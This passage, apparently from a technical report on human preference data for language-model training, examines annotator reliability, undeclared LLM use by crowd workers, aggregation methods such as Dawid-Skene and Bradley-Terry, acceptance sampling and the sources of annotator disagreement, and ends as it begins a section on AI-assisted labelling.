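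Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers about undeclared model use. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they attributed to a language model. The survey's headline figure of 44% is therefore a share of those 100 researchers, not of all respondents or of crowd workers. Among researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience, the figure was 60%. Nine respondents admitted to using generative AI on the survey itself.

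Most of the 44 had expected the problem. They usually noticed it from the writing style or unusually fast work (63.6% mentioned each), and only five had used detection software. Six said they had kept suspect answers in their data without marking or separating them.

A preference label gives a reviewer even less to go on, because a click on "A" has no writing style. Speed is still visible, but an annotator can copy a model's choice and wait a minute before submitting it. The label may even be more accurate than the annotator's own choice when the question is factual. The trouble is that the dataset then records a model's preference as a person's, and several annotators who use the same model will make the same mistakes. (Declared help from a model is a different matter, since the developer can record it and allow for it.)

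Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to find such annotators without knowing any correct answers. It looks for agreement between people that a model's labels cannot explain:

1. The developer has a language model label the same comparisons.
2. The developer groups together all the comparisons on which the model chose A, and separately those on which it chose B.
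3. Within a group, the developer measures how often an annotator and a colleague give the same answer to the same comparison.
4. From this, the developer subtracts how often the annotator's answer to one comparison matches the colleague's answer to a different one in the group.
5. The annotator's score is the average over the groups, weighted by their size.

Suppose that, in the group where the model chose A, careful annotators choose A in 60% of comparisons and B in 40%, and that two of them agree on the same comparison 80% of the time. Their answers on two different comparisons match by chance 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. An annotator who copies the model always answers A in this group, which matches a careful annotator's answer 60% of the time whether the comparisons are the same or different, so the score is zero.

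To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some annotators of the MultiPref comparisons with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers measured success by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen genuine annotator scores better than a randomly chosen cheater. The method's average AUC was 0.85, and the best older method's was 0.70. In the hardest tenth of the simulations, the method's AUC was at most 0.77, while the older methods' AUC was at most 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

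An AUC of 0.85 can help a developer decide whose work to examine, but dismissing people on that basis would be harsh, because the cheater looks better than the genuine annotator in about 15% of pairs. The method also works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheater, and it can miss people who read the responses and then mix the model's answer with their own. An annotator with sincere but unusual tastes would also score badly, because their choices would rarely match their colleagues'.

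Platforms can instead watch people work. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* quotes Scale AI workers who said that software called Hubstaff could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at the company said Hubstaff was used to pay workers accurately, not to actively monitor them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries on 27 October 2026 about how Outlier tracks and identifies its workers. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing. If the complaints succeed, developers may find it harder to prove who gave a label and how.

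### Majority votes and the mistakes annotators share

Since selection cannot guarantee good labels, developers also check the labels themselves. A simple check is to have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a binary choice, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

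or about 90%. Now suppose that all three misread the same tenth of the items, perhaps because the guideline is misleading, and are still right 80% of the time on the rest. The majority is right on 0.9 × 0.896 of the items, or about 81%.

| Annotators per item | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, a tenth of items misread by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.6% |
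| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 88.2% |

Adding annotators cannot raise the values in the last column above 90%. The agreement statistics won't reveal the problem either, because the shared misreadings raise agreement between any two annotators from 68% to 71.2%.

The design of the labelling screen is one source of shared mistakes. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026) reports an experiment with five designs for labelling tweets. Depending on the design, annotators marked 52% to 59% of tweets as offensive and 27% to 34% as hate speech. If a developer used only one design, adding annotators would not reveal which way it had shifted their labels.

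### Settling disagreements by discussion

Adjudication can correct some errors that survive a vote. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic damage on a five-point scale. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 images, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

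Individual specialists had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that that consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote found 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were found only through discussion. The majority's grades still agreed closely with the final grades overall, with a weighted kappa of 0.91, so someone who looked only at that figure would not have known how many of these cases the vote had missed.

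The discussions worked partly by improving the guideline. Dust and lens marks that resembled tiny lesions had caused disagreements across many images. Some specialists had also defined macular oedema, a related condition, more broadly than others. The group settled on more precise boundaries between the grades, and many of the initial disagreements then disappeared.

Errors in the test labels also hid a real improvement in Krause and colleagues' model. When they gave the model sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse disease hardly improved when measured against the majority vote, but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades.

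However, the specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so if all three had made the same mistake, the procedure would not have caught it. Because the consensus counted as the truth, the figures above can't include any errors in it. A developer could estimate how common such errors are by sending a random sample of unanimous items to different specialists.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

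A majority vote treats all annotators as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene published an alternative in 1979 that estimates the annotators' accuracy and the correct labels together, even though the developer knows neither at the start. It assigns each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label when the true label is A and when it is B. The procedure alternates between two steps:

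1. Using the current confusion matrices, calculate the probability that each item's true label is A or B. The first round usually starts from the majority vote.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate each annotator's confusion matrix. Then return to the first step, and stop when the results no longer change.

Suppose we currently estimate that Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Carl 60%, and that labels A and B are equally common. Ana chooses A, and the other two choose B. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the true label is A, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is B. The probability that the true label is A is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so Ana's vote outweighs the other two. In the next step, the item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for Ana and 0.2 for each of the others.

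The method can use even a saboteur's votes. If an annotator consistently picks the worse response, their confusion matrix has high off-diagonal values, so the method counts their vote for B as evidence for A.

The calculation assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators' mistakes are independent. Undeclared model use breaks the independence assumption. If three of five annotators copy the same model, which is right 70% of the time, they always form the majority. The procedure therefore starts by treating the model's answers as true and gives the three copiers a reliability of 100%. An honest annotator who is right 90% of the time matches the model on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66% of items, and gets a reliability of 66%. Further rounds don't change these estimates. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the Dawid-Skene method became much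 worse at identifying cheaters as more of them copied a model.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this approach to preference data. Their method, RGPO, counts each annotation as a choice of A, a choice of B or a tie, and estimates the true preference as Dawid and Skene would. It removes comparisons for which a tie is the most probable true preference. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight in training that depends on how far reliable annotators agree:

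s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

Here P is the share of votes for A, with ties left out and more reliable annotators counting for more. The value s is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the votes are evenly split. λ controls how steeply the weight rises. With λ set to 1, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators has a weight of about 0.51, so it influences the model more than half as much as a unanimous choice. Every comparison that stays in the dataset has a weight of at least 0.5.

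Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. RGPO classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote, and the models trained on the rest generally did better. In one test, a small Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

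Such gains suggest that the weighted data was more useful for training, but they don't show that the inferred preferences were correct. *Who Said What* (2017) modelled individual doctors' labels for retinal images and tested its results more directly, against grades that three specialists had settled by discussion.

The reliability scores would also make poor qualification records. Several MultiPref annotators had very low scores mainly because they had labelled few items, which left the estimates unstable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator.

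RGPO explicitly assumes that a "latent true preference exists". The paper adds that this requires only a way of combining varied opinions, not one objectively correct answer. But the formulas still treat departures from the inferred preference as errors. If most annotators like short answers and a few consistently prefer long ones, the few will get lower reliability scores however carefully they read.

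### Checking a random sample of finished labels

Unlike these methods on their own, acceptance sampling can bound the number of wrong labels in a finished dataset, provided someone can recognise a wrong label. The developer draws a random sample from a batch, has a checker relabel it, and accepts the batch if the number of errors does not exceed a limit set in advance.

Suppose the checker finds no errors in 300 labels. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

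p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors would raise it to about 2.6%.

The limit applies to the batch as a whole. If 1% of the comparisons concern medicine, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and finding no errors in those three only shows that the error rate for medicine is below 63%. A developer who cares about medicine has to sample those comparisons separately. Letting a vendor resubmit a failed batch also weakens the result. A batch with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 22% chance if the vendor can submit it unchanged up to five times, with a fresh sample each time.

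The sample must also be random. AIMLab Technion's *Multisource domain training with retinal expert-in-the-loop* describes a project in which a retinal specialist reviewed 3,984 of 91,984 training images and changed 65% of the labels. The team had chosen images on which its model disagreed with the label, so 65% is not an estimate of the error rate across all the labels. The review doesn't give an upper limit on that rate either, because nobody reviewed the other 88,000 images.

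In the data lifecycle that Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) describe in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, a team looks for faults and corrects them during data analysis, then uses data testing to estimate how many remain. A model-guided search is an efficient way to find faults, but the estimate requires a random sample drawn after the corrections.

Checkers make mistakes too. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong and the checker independently gives the wrong answer on 5% of binary items. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

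0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.019 + 0.049 = 0.068

The checker therefore disputes 6.8% of the labels, more than three times the true error rate. A developer who knows the checker's error rate, e, can work back from the observed disagreement, d:

true error rate = (d − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.02

The estimated error rate is sensitive to e, the checker's own error rate. With the same 6.8% disagreement, the estimate would be 3.0% if e were 4%, and 0.9% if e were 6%. Sampling adds uncertainty too. In a sample of 300, the margin of error on the disagreement is almost three percentage points, so the true error rate could be from zero to about 5%.

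This calculation also casts doubt on perfect results. A checker who independently errs on 5% of items would dispute about 15 labels in 300 even if every label were correct. The chance of disputing none is about one in five million. If a check reports no errors in 300 labels, then either the checker errs on far fewer than 5% of items or the check was not independent, perhaps because the checker could see the original labels and tended to accept them.

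### What counts as an error in a preference label

Each method needs something to stand in for the true label, and errors in this substitute are hard for the method to detect.

| Method | What it treats as the true label | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance tests and gold items | The developer's answer | A mistake in the answer key |
| Majority vote | The answer most annotators give | A mistake most of them share |
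| Adjudication | The consensus after discussion | A mistake on which everyone agreed at the start |
| Dawid-Skene | A hidden label that best explains all the votes | Mistakes copied from the same source |
| RGPO | A hidden preference for A, for B or for neither | A sincere minority view treated as unreliable |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | None for individual items, but careful people must share information that the model lacks | A cheater who mixes the model's answers with their own |
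| Acceptance sampling | The checker's answer, corrected for the checker's error rate | A mistake that annotator and checker share |

For general preferences, the checker is the weakest point. Two people often disagree on 30% of comparisons. If a developer treated this as a 30% error rate for the checker, error-free labels would produce 30% disagreement and labels with 2% errors would produce 30.8%. The developer would have to relabel about 12,600 comparisons to reduce the margin of error to that 0.8-point difference, and would also have to know that the checker's rate was exactly 30%. It is doubtful that such a rate means anything, since many of the checker's "errors" would be differences in taste.

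The calculation works much better for a narrow requirement with a factual answer, such as the earlier requirement that at most one in a thousand comparisons about medicine doses may favour a wrong dose. To support this with 95% confidence, pharmacists would have to check 2,995 randomly chosen comparisons and find no errors. If they overlooked 5% of the wrong labels, the upper bound on the error rate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.105%. But a dataset with an error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would fail this check 78% of the time, so a developer would probably choose a larger sample and allow a few errors.

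## When people disagree about a model's answer, is there a correct label?

A checker who disputes a label has found an error only if the item has a correct label. A question about a medicine dose has one. When two people choose different answers to an open question, whether there is a correct label depends on why they disagreed.

### Five reasons to disagree

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort labelling tasks by how much they depend on the annotator's beliefs. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise from inattention or unclear instructions. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on personal experience, and Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement there as a signal worth keeping. But they add that even subjective tasks contain some noise, so knowing the type of task doesn't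 show whether a particular disagreement is signal or noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation.

At least five reasons matter for preference data. The examples below are illustrations.

| Why two annotators disagree | Example | What could reveal it | Is there a correct label? |
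|---|---|---|---|
| One made a mistake | One did not notice a wrong dose | Expert review | Yes |
| The task is unclear | The prompt asks for "a short summary" without giving a length | Completing the prompt and labelling again | Only after someone completes the task |
| They read a criterion differently | "Helpful" means thorough to one and reassuring to the other | Interviews, or a separate question for each quality | Yes, once the guideline picks a reading |
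| They hold different values | One wants frank advice about drug use and the other wants a refusal | Asking again later: each gives the same answer | Only after someone decides whose values count |
| One has no settled opinion | Both responses are polite greetings | Asking again later: the answer changes | No, because there is no preference to record |

The dataset looks the same in all five cases, with one vote for A and one for B.

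### What divides annotators in practice

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagreed in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. From 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, the researchers developed ten categories of reasons for disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more diverging pairs from each dataset, and a pair could belong to several categories.

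| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
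| Refusals | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's good qualities, while the other played the part and showed a command prompt. Both responses are based on reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotators' errors. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the categories describe differences between the responses that could explain a disagreement, whether or not they caused it. The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and no category covers an annotator who clicked without reading. If a careless annotator happens to pick the longer answer, the pair still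 looks like a disagreement about length. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

Their finding about reward models doesn't depend on the causes of disagreement. A reward model that reflected people's views would give two responses similar scores when annotators were divided. One model, trained to predict majority scores in HelpSteer2, scored the responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. It was 0.86 points when most annotators called a tie.

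Bradley-Terry reward models also scored the two answers in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. Using a small reward gap to identify pairs that divided annotators gave an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A language model trained with such scores would learn to favour one answer about as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

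### Two groups with the same 70%

Even a perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish two very different groups of annotators if they choose Response A at the same overall rate, because the formula uses only that rate. If either group chooses Response A in 70% of comparisons, training sets σ(gap) to 0.7, which gives a gap of about 0.85.

| | Everyone is unsure and picks A 70% of the time | 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B |
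|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 70% | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 70% |
| Fitted reward gap | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two different people agree | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% |
| One person makes the same choice again | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% | 100% |

Training the model to give Response A does little harm in the first group, where nobody minds much, but in the second group it gives 30% of people an answer they would reject every time. Annotators agree 58% of the time in both groups, so no statistic based on agreement can distinguish the two.

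Asking the same people again can distinguish the two groups. Each person in the first group has a 58% chance of repeating their earlier choice, so the chance that ten of them would all do so is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Real groups will be mixtures of the two, and estimating the mixture takes many more repeats.

### Are inconsistent answers preferences?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should test whether annotators' answers are stable before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes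 from confusion or inattention, and a genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what a good reply was.

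For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 prompts, favoring borderline cases, and had the same 100 people rate each one for harm from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent meaning as a list of numbers, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

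Neither figure measures only how often people change their minds. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses, so in about half the pairs the person may have preferred one reply. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%, and much closer to the 54.9% that an appendix gives for a larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

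The researchers then narrowed the PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
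| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

These cases show that such answers exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers classified only cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' own judgment, and they acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to decide what counted as a non-attitude.

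The reworded prompts in PluriHarms give stronger evidence. In three of the seven pairs, the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request. The same person's scores for the two prompts were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the four pairs where one prompt should have scored higher, the other prompt scored more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

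Even the matched requests are debatably equivalent. One asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and its partner asks for "detailed steps". Elsewhere in the study, a stated safe purpose is a reason for a lower harm score. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In a follow-up survey with new wordings and only 15 participants, about 13% (roughly two people) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

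### When removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict

To assess the effect on harm verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues instead calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. People below the median on this ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it. The paper reports that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

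The appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with drawing panels from all raters, using only the consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent ones changed 11. The two counts together make 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

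The measure is also doubtful for this dataset because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. Suppose a theme contains four prompts that range from harmless to clearly dangerous. One rater scores them 5, 35, 65 and 95, and another scores them 90, 92, 95 and 98. If both raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the first rater gets a far worse ratio despite following the differences in harm more closely. The changed verdicts therefore show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

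They also tested whether a developer could screen out inconsistent people in advance. Among 97 annotators, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological scores explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. This suggests that inconsistency isn't confined to an identifiable group, though the doubts about the ratio apply here too. Li and colleagues found that traits had a small connection with how harmful people rated the prompts, explaining 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm scores, and those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones.

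### Objections to testing for stability

Some researchers would argue that better statistical models can account for inconsistency, for instance by estimating a separate noise level for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but may be able to use a constructed preference if the wording stays fixed. They also argue that inconsistency leans towards permissive verdicts and so isn't ordinary random noise, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the doubtful ratio.

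The researchers argue that averaging over many labels doesn't remove an effect that pushes many people the same way, such as the wording of a prompt. This is their response to another objection, that existing methods already work and errors average out. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they harm trained models.

According to the paper, inattention alone would not explain inconsistent ratings, such as scores of 10 and 100 on the same greeting, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. The researchers accept that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to automatic rewards and synthetic data, but they expect human judgement to remain important for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

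In a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to estimate average consistency across the project, but not enough for a precise estimate for any one person. If someone makes the same choice in 14 of 20 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for their true consistency rate runs from about 48% to 85%.

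Repeats also can't reveal that people read a criterion differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass every stability test. The paper recommends interviews and comparisons between groups to find such differences.

### How training combines stable differences

Even if every choice is sincere and stable, training still has to combine the choices into one score per response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when choices depend on "hidden context", Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the others. Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. The Borda count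 is named after a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model and an equal chance of comparing any two responses.

In a hypothetical example, five annotators rank a short, a medium and a technical answer to the question about the blue sky. Three rank them short, medium, technical, and two rank them medium, technical, short.

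| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against technical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Technical | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each of the others by three votes to two. But the medium answer has the highest average, so the reward model scores it highest, about 0.3 above the short one. The model therefore predicts that annotators will prefer the medium answer to the short one 58% of the time, when they prefer the short one 60% of the time.

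If the developer had left out the technical answer, the short one would have scored highest. The result depends on which responses the developer chose to compare, so an inspector needs a record of how the developer generated and paired them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. In the example, the three annotators who favour the short answer could pretend to prefer technical to medium, and each false choice would look like an ordinary difference in taste. The averages would then be 60% for short, 50% for technical and 40% for medium, so short would win.

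Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for each person. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Including it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the model learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. It also warns that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

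*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule, whether or not the developer chose it. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while in RLHF the language model can produce endless responses and changes as the developer collects data. The Borda result is therefore only an approximate guide to what a real reward model will learn.

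Sometimes the hidden context is easy to record. In some comparisons in Anthropic's early dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in others they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Adding a field for the annotator's instruction would let a developer train a separate reward model for each instruction and decide openly how to weigh them.

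### When more than one answer is acceptable

A forced choice can also create a disagreement between people who would accept either response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts, many of which dealt with religion, language or regional identity. The paper uses the question of when Malaysia became independent as an illustration. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia.

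For 79% of the prompts, at least two participants accepted each of two or more responses. Choosing a single winner for these prompts would discard other responses with majority support. But the 79% figure is weak evidence of a hidden consensus. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they judged (625 of 963), and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test.

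The individual judgements are more informative. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), a participant accepted more than one response, often giving a reason that fitted the response. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis, not an estimate for Malaysia. Still, it suggests a simple addition to preference data, which is to ask whether each response is acceptable before asking which is better.

### Disagreement as noise to remove

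One prompt in MultiPref asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other begins to list methods. Annotators disagreed about which was better. A developer can handle the disagreement in at least three ways.

The traditional approach is to look for the correct label behind the conflicting votes. It has a good deal in its favour. Some annotators do misread responses, clearer instructions often remove disagreement, and the model has to say something to the user in any case. A requirement might read:

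"Three annotators shall label each pair independently, using version 4 of the guideline. If they disagree, a senior annotator shall decide and record the rule applied. A second panel shall reach the same result on at least 90% of a random sample of 300 pairs."

An inspector can check all of this, but passing those checks would not show that the agreed label measures what the developer cares about. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles who worked hard to reach high agreement in classifying violence on television, and succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

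### Disagreement as information to keep

A developer could instead record how opinion divides. The label for the pet question would then be a proportion, such as 70% for the response that rejects physical discipline, and it would be correct if it matched the proportion in some population. The developer has to say which one:

"The labels must estimate the preferences of adult users of the product in the United States. Annotators must be a random sample of these users, stratified by age and region. Each person's choice must count equally, and the dataset must keep the individual choices. Annotators must repeat 5% of comparisons after at least a week, and at least 80% of the repeated choices must match the original ones."

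This specifies a population, a sampling plan, an aggregation rule and a stability test. The choice of population affects how models rank. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by region, one model placed four places lower among participants in the United States than in the overall ranking, another placed seven lower in Asia, and a third placed seven higher in Africa. In simulations with American participants, letting 100 white people choose the model gave good average results for the whole population but worse results for people who were not white.

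Meeting the requirement for individual pairs takes many judgements. Estimating a 70% preference to within five percentage points takes about 323 people, or 3.2 million judgements for 10,000 pairs. Four labels per pair, as in MultiPref, are far too few. If the population is split 70 to 30, four randomly chosen people will be unanimous about 25% of the time. A developer could collect enough judgements for a few hundred important pairs and use a model to estimate the rest, but such estimates are still rough. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, and the models identified divided pairs with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65.

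An accurate proportion doesn't settle whether this population should decide, or whether what people prefer is good for them. Kirk and colleagues note that some participants want models to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. A proportion also doesn't determine what the model should say. Among the Americans in PRISM, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown beside three others, so any single model would leave many people with something they like less.

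### The label as a policy decision

On the third view, the pet question has no correct label until someone with authority decides how the model should behave. Zhang and colleagues observe that developers who worry about divided opinion often adopt a consistent policy, such as asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The requirement would be a written rule with an owner:

"A response that recommends causing pain to an animal must lose to one that does not. The head of model policy approved this rule on 1 March and must review it every year. Labels must follow it in at least 99% of a random sample of relevant pairs."

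Annotators would then be applying a prescriptive guideline, so an inspector could call a label wrong, and users and critics would know whom to challenge. But following the rule wouldn't show that the rule is wise or that the people it affects would accept it, and the labels wouldn't record the views of those who disagree.

A policy can also depend on the other two approaches. Zhang and colleagues mention another rule, under which the model refuses whenever any user thinks it should. If 100 people reviewed a harmless prompt and each had a 2% chance of marking it as unsafe by mistake, at least one would do so 87% of the time. The developer would have to remove mistakes before applying the rule, and would need to know how opinion divides to see how many people the rule overrules.

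The other two approaches also require a policy decision, because each needs a rule for turning conflicting choices into a label or a response. A majority vote gives a 30% minority the majority's answer, and Bradley-Terry training applies something close to a Borda count. Either may be reasonable, but a developer that writes "majority vote" into its data requirements should record who chose that rule and why, just as it would for the rule about animals.

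## What changes when AI models help to label or do it alone?

Developers now use AI models to help people label data or to label it without people. The developer can record and test this use of models, unlike crowd workers' undeclared use.

### Four ways to divide the work

A developer who wants to know whether responses break a rule about medical advice could use a model in several ways. The model might propose the label "violation" for a person to accept or change. It might point out that a response tells someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin, and leave the decision to the person. It might label every response while clinicians check a random sample. Or it might label every response from written principles, without anyone looking at individual responses.

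| Arrangement | Who answers for the label | What an inspector can check | What may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model proposes, person corrects | The person who accepted or changed it | Proposed and final labels; labels given without a proposal | Plausible mistakes that people accept |
| Model criticises, person decides | The person who decided | The critique; decisions made with and without it | Faults that the critique leaves out |
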